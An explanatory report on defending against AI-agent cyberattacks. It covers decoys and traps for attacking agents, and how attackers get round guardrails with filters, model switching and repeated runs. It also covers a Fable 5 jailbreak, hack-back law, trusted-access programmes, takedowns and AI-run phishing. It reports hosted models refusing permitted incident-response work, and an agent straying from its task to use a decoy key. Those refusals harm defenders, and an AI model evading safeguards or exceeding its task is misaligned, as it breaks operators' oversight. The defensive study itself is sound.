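If the defender knows about the flaw, fixing it is better still. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested a small model against a service that leaked a secret key. The model stole the protected records in 20 of 20 runs. With the leak removed, it stole them in none, so adding a decoy key could not reduce thefts further. The decoy did let the system identify the attacker and cut it off in 19 of 20 runs.

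Placement also mattered. In an earlier trial, another small model went straight to the leaked key and never looked at the decoys beside it. When a decoy key replaced the leaked one, agents usually took it. Defenders should put decoys in places that an attacker has to search, such as a password store, rather than in an unused part of the network.

### When the attacker expects deception

Most of these tests used agents that had not been prepared for decoys, but an operator can prepare them. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave an attacking agent a description of the signs that reveal common honeypots. The agent correctly identified 19% of the honeypots without the description and 97% with it. It mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time. Both versions of the agent saw nearly the same evidence, so the improvement came mostly from interpreting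 it correctly.

The honeypots in this test were well-known open-source products, and researchers had already published the signs that identify them. A defender who installs one with its standard settings should assume that a prepared agent will recognise it. Cordeiro and colleagues also found flaws that let an attacker disable one honeypot and falsify what another displayed, so decoys need security fixes like any other software.

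Decoys made for one organisation have fewer published signs that would reveal them. In tests of AgentSnare, the Rouxii agent exploited none of the 15 applications. This is weak evidence, because Rouxii exploited only three of them without any defence.

Suspicion can also make an agent less effective. Cox reports that in an earlier Tracebit study, warning agents about possible deception made them significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. An agent that suspects everything will leave some real targets alone. Preparing an agent for deception helps the attacker only if the agent can tell real targets from fake ones with some accuracy, as it could with the standard honeypots.

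An operator could also respond in other ways:

- **Filtering.** A reader of Schneier's blog predicted that attackers would notice their agents stopping, read the logs and add filters. This would probably work well against text that triggers guardrails, because the text looks out of place and Tracebit publishes its examples. A false report is harder to filter because it looks like the documents the agent came to find.
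- **Using several models.** If one model refuses to continue, the harness can pass the job to another. A defender can plant several kinds of text, but each has to suit a particular group of models. A second model could also check the first one's conclusions, though two models may believe the same false report.
- **Running many copies.** If Astra's true success rate against all nine of Tracebit's techniques is 80%, two independent runs would succeed at least once 96% of the time. Even the models that failed in all 40 runs might succeed occasionally. A true rate of 5% would produce 40 failures in a row about 13% of the time, and twenty more runs would then have a 64% chance of at least one success.
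- **Changing identity.** Roh and colleagues' router kept a record of each visitor, and their tests gave the attacker one fixed connection. An attacker who returned from a new address might start again with access to the real application.

A more general remedy is for agents to check each item they find, and they already do some of this. In one of Roh and colleagues' runs, ARTEX noticed that a decoy reported success even when it should have failed, and concluded that it could not trust the answer. But in five runs, ARTEX called one item a decoy or trap and still reported another planted secret as real.

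Models and harnesses have become better at rejecting planted instructions, so Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built traps that work without them. Their decoy services ask for something, such as a written explanation of a change, before handing over a fake prize. The wording of the answer helps to show which model wrote it. The method identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, and agents told to give a false name still left useful clues in their writing. A defender who knew the model could choose a trap that suits it, though this would be harder if the operator switched models.

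### Harm to the defender's own agents

A trap for AI agents can also affect the defender's own agents. If a company's maintenance agent runs on a hosted model and opens a decoy containing a context bomb, it may stop mid-task. Cox suggests choosing text that affects other companies' models but not the one the defender uses. This protects the defender's agents, but the text won't work against an attacker who uses the same model.

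Where decoy passwords are placed can reduce false alarms from legitimate agents. A maintenance agent with a specific job normally reads only the password it needs, while an intruder's agent is more likely to read them all. But a legitimate agent may stray from its job. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, such an agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a decoy key it found instead, and the system cut it off. This was a single trial with a small model, but Ghifiardi recommends treating any such alert as strong evidence of an intruder, but not proof, and responding with a reversible measure such as a 15-minute block.

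A router that moves visitors to a copy carries a similar risk. A customer mistaken for an attacker would place orders in a fake shop. In 117 test runs, the router never moved a simple program that followed links like an ordinary visitor. That program did not log in, search or upload anything, so real customers might set off more false alarms. Roh and colleagues advise the router's operators to keep a way to release people from the copy.

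An employee or the company's own security AI might also read the fake report and conclude that a real database was a decoy. The company therefore needs a protected list of what is fake, which anyone investigating an intrusion can access. A context bomb can also end up in the logs that a defending AI reads and might make that AI refuse to continue.

### Striking back at the operator's machine

Most of these traps act only on the defender's own systems, but Mantis's active mode takes control of someone else's computer. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledged that this raises ethical and legal problems and ran their tests only on isolated machines. *Say Shibboleth*, written by two of the three people behind Mantis with new co-authors, describes such methods as a form of hacking back and says they are not generally applicable.

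The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, or to damage one intentionally by sending it code or commands. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not a company's response to an intruder. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have protected companies from prosecution for some measures outside their own networks, but neither became law. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also prohibits unauthorised access and unauthorised acts intended to impair a computer.

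A defender would take a risk by relying on the argument that the attacker's own agent ran the command, because the defender wrote that command to gain access.

Striking back can also harm someone other than the attacker. The agents in the six-hour credential theft worked from the first victim's cloud servers, so a company that took over the attacking machine would have broken into another victim's systems. Even a trap that only wastes the attacker's tokens can run up someone else's bill if the operator is using a stolen account.

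The method may not work against a careful operator. AgentTrap tried to get attacking agents to hand over the key to their own AI account, and succeeded in 9 of 48 runs. Several agents running on Claude models recognised the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Another agent, Strix, ran its tools in a sandbox without access to the key, so it could not have handed the key over even if the model had agreed. A defender who captures a key should report it to the provider and not log in with it, because logging in could itself be unauthorised access.

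## What happens when safety rules restrict the defender but not the attacker?

A hosted model may refuse to help the victim of an attack because the evidence looks like an attack. Hugging Face, which ran into this problem in July 2026, calls it guardrail lockout. Providers now offer models with fewer restrictions to vetted defenders, but defenders have to get approval in advance, and the models still refuse some work. Defenders can avoid the provider's filters by running a model privately, though few small organisations can do this.

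### Why defence can look like attack

Investigators who find an unfamiliar program on a server may paste its code into a model and ask what it does. A criminal who wants to improve the program may paste in the same code. Investigators may also need working attack code to replay an attack in a copy of their systems and see how the intruder got in, or to check that a repaired program withstands the exploit.

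The provider sees the text of a request but usually cannot tell who owns the system it concerns. In *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have*, Milner and Weinberger of the security company Echo argue that the difference between defence and attack is often who gives a command, which system they control and what authority they have. A legitimate user can state these things in the request, but an attacker can make the same claims. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms.

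Even a filter that rarely blocks anything can disrupt a long investigation. Suppose it blocks 1% of requests at random and the investigation needs 500 requests. The investigators should expect about five refusals, and the chance of at least one is 99%. If the provider cuts the blocking rate by 60%, they should still expect two, and the chance of at least one is 87%. Unlike the random refusals in this example, real ones are most likely on the most hostile parts of the evidence, which investigators most need to understand.

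### How Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion

After the intrusion, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events to analyze. Its team first submitted them to leading hosted models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels the intruder used to send commands. Hugging Face did not name the providers.

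The team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. Agents using the model went through the whole log, reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, collected technical clues that could reveal the same intruder elsewhere, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, though this is the company's own estimate and it has a commercial interest in open models. Running the model privately also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company.

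The lockout affected only the investigation, not the original detection. Hugging Face does not say how long the refusals delayed the investigation. Delays at this stage can do harm because a stolen credential stays usable until someone identifies and cancels it.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It told the providers about the problem and advised other defenders to vet a capable private model before an incident. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, went further and said there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). The case only partly supports that view, because the intruders were OpenAI models running with reduced refusals.

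### Access for vetted defenders

A trusted-access programme gives the provider some information that its filters lack. Applicants prove who they are, describe their security work and secure their accounts. The provider then relaxes some of the filters for those accounts.

In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, says that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the guardrails. This seems too strong, because OpenAI had started such a programme in February, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The rules in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, written when GPT-5.5 was its main model, already covered malware analysis. But such a programme does little for a company that has not joined when an attack begins, and Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme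 only after the intrusion.

The table summarises the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and in the help pages for Daybreak, OpenAI's security suite.

| Access level | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Identity or business check, a second login step, access keys replaced at least weekly |
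| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, exploit development | Evidence of testing work, phishing-resistant login, background checks, at most 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Detailed review in collaboration with the US government, at most 25 users |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, checking fixes | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key |
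| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, exploit development | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. Even two days is too long for a company that applies in the middle of an attack. From 15 December 2026, Defense members will also need phishing-resistant login and can no longer use long-lived access keys.

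Approval does not relax the filters on every model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red access. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says an administrator must enable the reduced refusals before they take effect. Both companies warn that models may still refuse requests from approved users.

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons an organisation may not qualify, including work that Anthropic cannot verify, a risk that someone could force the organisation to share its access, and customers that are mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies.

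Anthropic accepts applications for access from government testing teams, and OpenAI has a separate application for governments. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the June expansion included power, water and healthcare organisations, and NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access too.

Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Anthropic's programme for clients needs separate approval for each service, and OpenAI directs such firms to a partner programme. Small organisations often hire outside firms to investigate a break-in, so they should ask whether the firm already has approval for client work.

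### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

A provider can also release one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but only approved organisations and individuals can use Mythos.

Fable's automatic filters check every request. If they block one, such as a request to develop an exploit, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic tells people doing security work to expect "high fallback rates". *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are just as strong. The test covered Anthropic's general products, so it does not show how often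 Fable would accept the log of a real intrusion.

This arrangement depends on the filters working. The US government suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June after reports of a jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable returned with a new filter that stops the technique in more than 99% of cases. Stricter filters are also likely to block more defenders. The suspension is another reason to have a fallback, since even an approved defender can lose access to a hosted model overnight.

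A developer can also give defenders a model's results without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model themselves. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a business customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers do not need to join the verification programme, and they cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Claude Security would not have solved Hugging Face's problem, because it examines code, not attack logs. Anthropic is also working with companies that make incident response tools, which could help more.

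### How widely to open the programmes

Stricter checks on applicants keep out more impostors but also turn away more genuine defenders. As an illustrative example, suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 100 are impostors. A check that catches 90% of impostors and wrongly rejects 5% of genuine applicants would admit 10 impostors and turn away 495 defenders. A stricter check that catches 99% of impostors but rejects 20% of genuine applicants would admit one impostor and turn away 1,980 defenders. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

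A wrongly rejected defender may have little recourse. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user on OpenAI's forum wrote that they had been turned down and that support could not explain why. The reply was that the programme allowed neither retries nor appeals. One complaint does not show how common this is. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

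The extra harm an impostor can do with a hosted model depends on what they could do without it. Someone who can run an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 privately gains only the hosted model's additional capabilities, and has to accept the provider's monitoring to get them. Wider access is therefore easier to justify for hosted models that open-weight models have matched than for the strongest hosted models.

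Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, and that open models are the fastest way to give those capabilities to everyone, "not just the biggest companies". He told Forlini that a defender in the middle of an incident needs tools that won't refuse and a provider that won't flag the account.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, the nonprofit that tested GLM-5.2's refusals, thinks Delangue overstates the case for open models. The Next Web reports his view that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

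The Hugging Face case supports Delangue on one point, that a private model can be very useful to a team that knows how to run it. But Hugging Face had the staff and machines to run one, and a typical hospital does not. Open models also reach people who want no guardrails. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers advertised them as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. SecureWorld notes that ThreatDown has a commercial interest in such findings, and downloads do not show how many users were attackers.

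Providers have set up programmes for defenders who lack money and staff:

- In October, Anthropic (2026) launched one that gives defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks access to models and on-site engineers. It also began offering open-source projects free security scans.
- Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to $15 million in credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with up to $100,000 for each smaller one.
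- OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to seek subsidised access, but does not guarantee it.

Credits help only if someone has time to use them. A town with one IT employee would probably gain more from an engineer or an outside firm that already has approval. Joining may also expose the customer to legal risk. OpenAI's terms require most customers to cover third-party claims if anyone, which could include a thief, uses their access credentials in breach of the rules. A small organisation should therefore read the terms before accepting a free account.

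### What to test before an incident

An organisation can find most of these problems in an afternoon by testing with the log of a practice attack whose answers it already knows. If it cannot run a private model, it can ask its security firm to do the same test.

The test should show whether the model can find every stolen credential, including those in scrambled traffic, without reporting thefts that never happened. A small model may be good enough, but the organisation should compare its answers with those of a stronger one.

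The organisation also needs to know whether it has permission to use the model this way. OpenAI suggests checking a new account with a harmless request, such as summarising a security checklist. This confirms that the account works, but not that the model will read attack code. A better test is to run the practice log through the same account and model that investigators would use, within the approved scope. Open-weight models can also refuse, so they need the same test.

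An intruder may control part of the network, so the private model should run on separate machines that work when the main network is down. Staff should download it beforehand and keep the software around it up to date, as Milner and Weinberger advise. Otherwise the investigation tool could give the intruder another way in. The rules on open-source models may also change. In July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was considering banning them.

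Cost is likely to be a bigger obstacle for private models than for hosted ones. If each of 17,000 events takes 500 tokens, reading the log once with Mythos 5.2 costs about $68 at the list price. Agents reread much of their material, so the real bill would be higher, and a spending or usage limit could stop the work halfway. Saxe estimated that a private copy of GLM-5.2 would need eight data-centre chips. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure claimed that "4 sparks", apparently small Nvidia computers, would be enough. By renting a server for the test, the organisation could find out what it needs before buying anything.

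The log of an intrusion may contain working passwords and customers' private data, so the organisation has to decide in advance what may leave its systems. Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Organisations that want OpenAI to retain no data must arrange this separately. Investigators could remove the passwords before sending a log, but they would first have to find them all, and a simple search at Hugging Face failed to do so.

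## What does a hostile operator still depend on that others can cut off?

An operator with a private model still needs somewhere to run it, addresses to attack from, servers to control the machines it takes over, and usually a way to make money. Other people supply most of these and can cut the operator off, but the effect is often temporary. In June 2026 police took down the servers of StealC, a password-stealing program, and by November its operators had rebuilt the network. Operators can also steal what they need from their victims.

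| What the operator needs | Who can interrupt it | Common way round |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | The provider, by banning accounts | Stolen or newly registered accounts |
| Computing power for a private model | Cloud companies, and governments that control chip exports | A victim's cloud account |
| Network addresses | Internet and cloud companies | Relays through other people's machines |
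| Control servers and web domains | Hosting companies, domain registries and police | Hosts that ignore complaints |
| Stolen credentials | Their owners, by cancelling them | Further thefts |
| Money and buyers | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and police | Laundering services |

### Bans by AI providers

A provider that notices misuse can ban the account and search for others that behave the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some by suspected state groups. Many of the attackers avoided the risk of a ban by stealing API keys. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a hosted model, with the use billed to the key's owner.

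In spring 2026 a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's software collected keys that customers had exposed in public, then switched between them, so its requests blended in with those of the real owners. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

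Cancelling a stolen key stops the thief, but someone has to notice the theft first. Customers can help by limiting the spending on each key and the addresses that can use it. Business Standard (2026), citing the security company CrowdStrike, describes a case from May 2026 in which hijacked AI access produced nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. A simple limit would have cut these requests short.

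Attackers also open their own accounts. In May, Google described automated systems that register accounts in bulk, use up the free trials and switch to new accounts. Others buy access. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a criminal group that steals credentials for AI tools and sells them to other groups. In *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, Mitchell (2026) reports that average prices for such credentials more than doubled in 2026 and links this to rising demand. Bans may also have made working accounts scarcer.

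Buyers cannot trust these sellers either. Anthropic found one group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole their credentials.

### Computing power in a victim's cloud account

Cloud companies usually ask new customers for identity or payment details and limit how many powerful graphics chips they can rent without requesting a higher quota. These checks make it harder for an operator to rent a large server under a false name, but an intruder using someone else's account avoids the identity or payment check.

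That happened in an intrusion in April 2026, which Google described in September. The intruder used an access token that someone had exposed on GitHub to enter a company's cloud account. Mitchell reports that the intruder then switched on AI services there, set up tools for reaching models, started new servers and asked for a higher quota of graphics hardware. SiliconANGLE says the intruder started servers with high-performance graphics chips. Both accounts can be right if the intruder used up the company's existing quota and wanted more.

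The intruder avoided the identity check and the bill, but still needed the cloud company to approve the extra hardware. The company could have confirmed the request with a second person at the customer's organization, using contact details that the intruder could not change with the stolen token. Lojo (2026) points out in *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* that firms managing cloud accounts for others may notice unusual quota requests and costs before the customer does.

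An intruder who needs no extra quota is harder to spot. UNC6508, the suspected Chinese group that Google thinks ran open-weight models in breached clouds, had previously stayed in some research networks for more than a year. Research institutions already use a lot of computing power, so they may not notice a little more, according to Ticong (2026) in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. Ticong recommends matching every use of graphics chips to an approved project and person. The servers an intruder set up keep running after a stolen password is changed, so changing the password is not enough.

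### What a private model costs to run

Saxe estimated that it takes eight Nvidia H200 chips to run GLM-5.2. Each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1,128. A model with 750 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 750 gigabytes, which leaves about 380 for the text its agents are working on. A server with eight of these chips can handle many agents at once, though each agent slows down as more are added.

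Rental prices vary with supplier and demand. At an assumed $3 to $6 per chip per hour, the eight-chip server would cost $24 to $48 an hour, or roughly $17,000 to $35,000 for a month running continuously. Buying one would probably cost several hundred thousand dollars, and it would draw about 10 kilowatts. A small model needs far less hardware. At half a byte per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card.

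A successful criminal group can afford the large server. Ukrainian authorities say one ransomware network extorted $40.5 million from at least 28 companies (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine exposes ransomware network extorting US oil, healthcare firms*). The average of about $1.4 million per company would rent the server for three to seven years. A beginner who has not yet extorted anyone would find the server much harder to afford, and has more reason to steal access or use a small model.

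A state could run a hundred such servers for about $2 million to $3.5 million a month. It can buy the hardware, keep it on its own territory and protect the staff from arrest, and it does not need to sell what it steals. But it still has to reach foreign networks. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used disposable hosting servers and web domains, and UNC6508 sent its traffic through machines in the US to make the traffic look ordinary. Foreign hosting companies and police can interrupt this infrastructure even when they cannot reach the model.

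### Chip export controls

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Exporters need a licence for covered chips, which limits how many a country can accumulate. This limit matters most to organisations that need thousands of chips, such as developers of large models. The controls might therefore slow the improvement of future open-weight models, but they cannot affect those already released.

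Export controls on chips are a weak defence against an operator who needs only eight. Smugglers can hide eight chips more easily than eight thousand, and an operator can rent chips in another country or use a victim's, as UNC6508 seems to have done.

### How soon seized networks come back

Police can seize control servers, redirect the web domains that infected machines contact, and copy the stolen data they find. Most recent operations of this kind belong to Operation Endgame, an international campaign that began in 2024 against the tools criminals use to get into networks. These operations target ordinary criminal services, but a hostile operator with AI agents may buy passwords and network access from the same suppliers. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that stolen or abused identities were involved in 83% of compromises in the second half of 2025.

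The figures below come from Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*, Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026), and Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026).

| Date | Main targets | Servers | Domains | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | DanaBot and six other malware families | About 300 | 650 | DanaBot returned after about six months |
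| June 2026 | StealC and other malware services | 326 | 142 | StealC returned within five months |
| November 2026 | StealC, Gootloader and CastleRAT | 235 | 257 | Too early to tell |

The security company Zscaler reported the new version of DanaBot in November 2025. StealC's operators rebuilt with help from Virtualine, a "bulletproof" host, which promises criminals it will ignore complaints. The U.S. Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) describes a protection plan that Virtualine advertised in March. If police asked about a customer, Virtualine would move the customer's server to an unconnected shell company and switch it back on.

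The FBI seized Virtualine's main web domain in October, but two weeks later investigators still had more than 100 StealC servers to take down. The tracing company TRM Labs warned that a domain seizure does not establish "that the operator has stopped working" (Kapko, 2026, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*).

Rebuilding carries risks for the criminals. *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (Martin, 2026) quotes Carsten Meywirth, a German police chief, as saying that anyone who rebuilds after a police action leaves new leads. Each rebuild also takes time and money. Agents could reduce both, since the Russian group in Anthropic's report already used AI to register domains and set up its servers.

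Some takedowns have longer-lasting effects. The November operation also cleaned 681 hacked websites that had been spreading Gootloader, a program that gave ransomware groups access to victims' computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that US authorities removed the malware from more than 100 servers under a court order. The criminals would have to break into those machines again to use them. By then, however, Gootloader had been operating since 2018 and had contributed to losses of about $28.8 million.

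### Payments, sanctions and arrests

Cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, so investigators can follow them from a victim to an exchange that verifies its customers' identities, and can also see whom a criminal pays. TRM Labs found payments to Virtualine from StealC and from five ransomware groups. Only about 5% of the direct payments it traced to Virtualine in 2026 came from ransomware, while nearly 44% came from a Russian drug marketplace, so Virtualine could survive losing its ransomware customers.

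Criminals use laundering services to make their money harder to trace. *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform Taken Out by FBI and Europol* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the FBI, Europol and others seized the domain of one such service, AudiA6, and arrested suspects in June 2026. Authorities can also freeze the money. Martin reports that investigators restricted access to €41 million in cryptocurrency during the June action against StealC and other malware. The November action brought no cryptocurrency seizures, charges or arrests.

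Sanctions make it illegal for companies in the country that imposes them to do business with a named person or firm. They work against a criminal who needs a bank, an exchange or a reputable supplier. The target can get around them by operating under a new name. After the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian hosting company Aeza Group in July 2025, Aeza moved part of its network to a British front company, which the Treasury sanctioned that November.

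Arrests remove people, who are harder to replace than servers. *Police Target KillSec Ransomware Group with Arrests and Seizures* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that police disrupted KillSec and arrested several key suspects. In November, Ukraine arrested four suspected key members of the $40.5 million network after 66 searches. But the authorities linked that network to more than 60 people in eight jurisdictions, including former members of Conti, a ransomware gang that broke up in 2022.

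A lone operator who uses agents instead of a gang of 60 has no accomplices who might make a mistake or talk to the police. But arresting that operator may end the whole operation, provided that nobody else can take over the agents.

### Attribution and deterrence

Investigators used to treat skill as a clue to who was behind an attack, because only states and a few criminal groups could run a complex campaign. Anthropic says this clue is no longer reliable. Working hours are also a weaker clue. In one espionage operation by Chinese-speaking attackers, AI agents kept collecting information and looking for flaws while their operators were away.

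Operators still make mistakes that can identify them. One criminal linked to ShinyHunters exposed the address of their server. Anthropic could also identify two of the Chinese-speaking operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If the attacker runs a private model, investigators depend more on hosting and payment records, which is another reason to preserve those records when seizing servers.

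Attribution takes time even when the source is not trying to hide. For ten days in July, Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI's models had attacked it. If a government had blamed a hostile state during that time and retaliated, it would have punished the wrong party. Victims who strike back run the same risk, in addition to facing legal limits.

Threats of punishment work on the operator, since the agent has nothing to lose. They depend on investigators identifying the operator and a government being willing to make an arrest, and many state-backed groups need not fear arrest. Anthropic notes that AI lowers the cost of each campaign while the possible reward stays much the same. If the chance of arrest does not rise, more attacks will seem worth the risk.

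### Sharing warnings quickly

Victims can help others by sharing indicators, which are technical clues such as an attacker's addresses, domains and malware fingerprints. Agents can make many of these outdated sooner. The Russian group's agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, so a fingerprint of one version might not match the next. The agents in the six-hour credential theft also kept changing addresses.

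A description of an attacker's method stays useful longer than the details of any one attack. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, using nearly the same technique each time. If the attacks were evenly spaced and the first victim noticed immediately, a warning sent after six hours would have reached about 28 of the companies before they were attacked, and one sent after two days would have reached only about 15. The warning would have to describe the technique, because the attacker adapted the details to each company.

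Stolen logins remain useful to an attacker who changes everything else. According to Martin, police found about 6.4 million of them in November, taken from more than 40,000 victims. The police are passing the data to services such as Have I Been Pwned, where people can check whether criminals have their details. Once the owner changes a password and ends any open sessions, the stolen copy is useless to every buyer, whichever model they run.

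## How does defence differ when the target is a person or a physical supply?

Fraud and influence campaigns need no software flaw, because a person who believes a message can send the money or spread the claim. Biological misuse needs physical materials, which an AI cannot supply by generating text. The defender still cannot make the AI refuse, so they have to guard a step the attacker must pass, such as a bank transfer, a new account or an order for DNA. Checks at some of these steps can stop the attacker outright, but no comparable check protects a person's judgement.

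### What AI-run fraud costs

Reported losses to internet crime reached $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Of about a million complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI. Those complaints accounted for $893 million, or about 4% of the losses, and $632 million of that went to investment scams.

The $893 million figure is a poor measure of how much fraud AI runs. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and the FBI thinks many do not. But a complaint may also mention AI that played only a small part, and some of these scams would have worked without it.

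Scam workers' accounts suggest that AI use is already common. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams, in which a supposed friend or partner leads the victim into a fake investment. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% found victims and built their trust by text, and managers then took over to ask for money. A language model could do most of the work of finding victims and building their trust.

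Gressel and colleagues also had 22 people chat for a week with two partners, one human and one an AI that they thought was human. The participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human. The study was small, and complying with a researcher's request is a much smaller step than investing one's savings. Three popular content filters flagged none of the romance scam conversations they were tested on, probably because a friendly chat looks harmless.

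### Controlled studies of AI-written phishing

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of personalised phishing, covering 7,741 employees of a German university. The researchers searched the web for each person's email address. Small models running on the researchers' own hardware then summarised the results and wrote an email based on them, at about $0.03 per email. A researcher wrote another 100 personalised emails by hand, taking seven minutes on each.

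| Type of email | Delivered | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. The true effect is probably smaller, because most of the generic emails went to people with no public information online. Among small groups who had such information, 3.3% to 7.6% clicked on the generic emails. However, the university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably reduced clicks on every type of email. Stronger models might also write more convincing emails.

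Smaller studies produced very different rates. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found that 54% of recipients clicked on AI-written emails. The rate was the same for emails written by human experts and 12% for a control email. With only 101 participants across four groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the AI and the experts. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), AI-written emails fooled 11% of 108 older volunteers. These rates depend heavily on who receives the email and what it offers, so they can't be used to predict the rate at a particular company.

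Even a low click rate is a problem for a company if one click can let an intruder in. If each of 50 employees independently has a 10% chance of clicking, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will. Training that cut each employee's chance to 2% would still leave a 64% chance of at least one click. Czybik and colleagues therefore consider training less reliable than technical limits on what a compromised account can do.

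### Why spotting fakes is a weak defence

Filters did little better than people in the university study. When the researchers tested the university's commercial mail filter on 3,949 of their emails, it flagged one.

Voices are also hard to judge. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played recordings to 604 listeners for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. When listeners heard a real voice and then its clone, they thought the same person was speaking about 80% of the time. A separate group judged whether single recordings were real, and correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. The speakers were strangers, so people might do better with a relative's voice, though a frightening call leaves little time to listen carefully.

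At those rates, a listener's suspicion is of little use. If 10 of every 1,000 calls used a cloned voice, the listener would correctly suspect six and wrongly suspect about 323 genuine callers.

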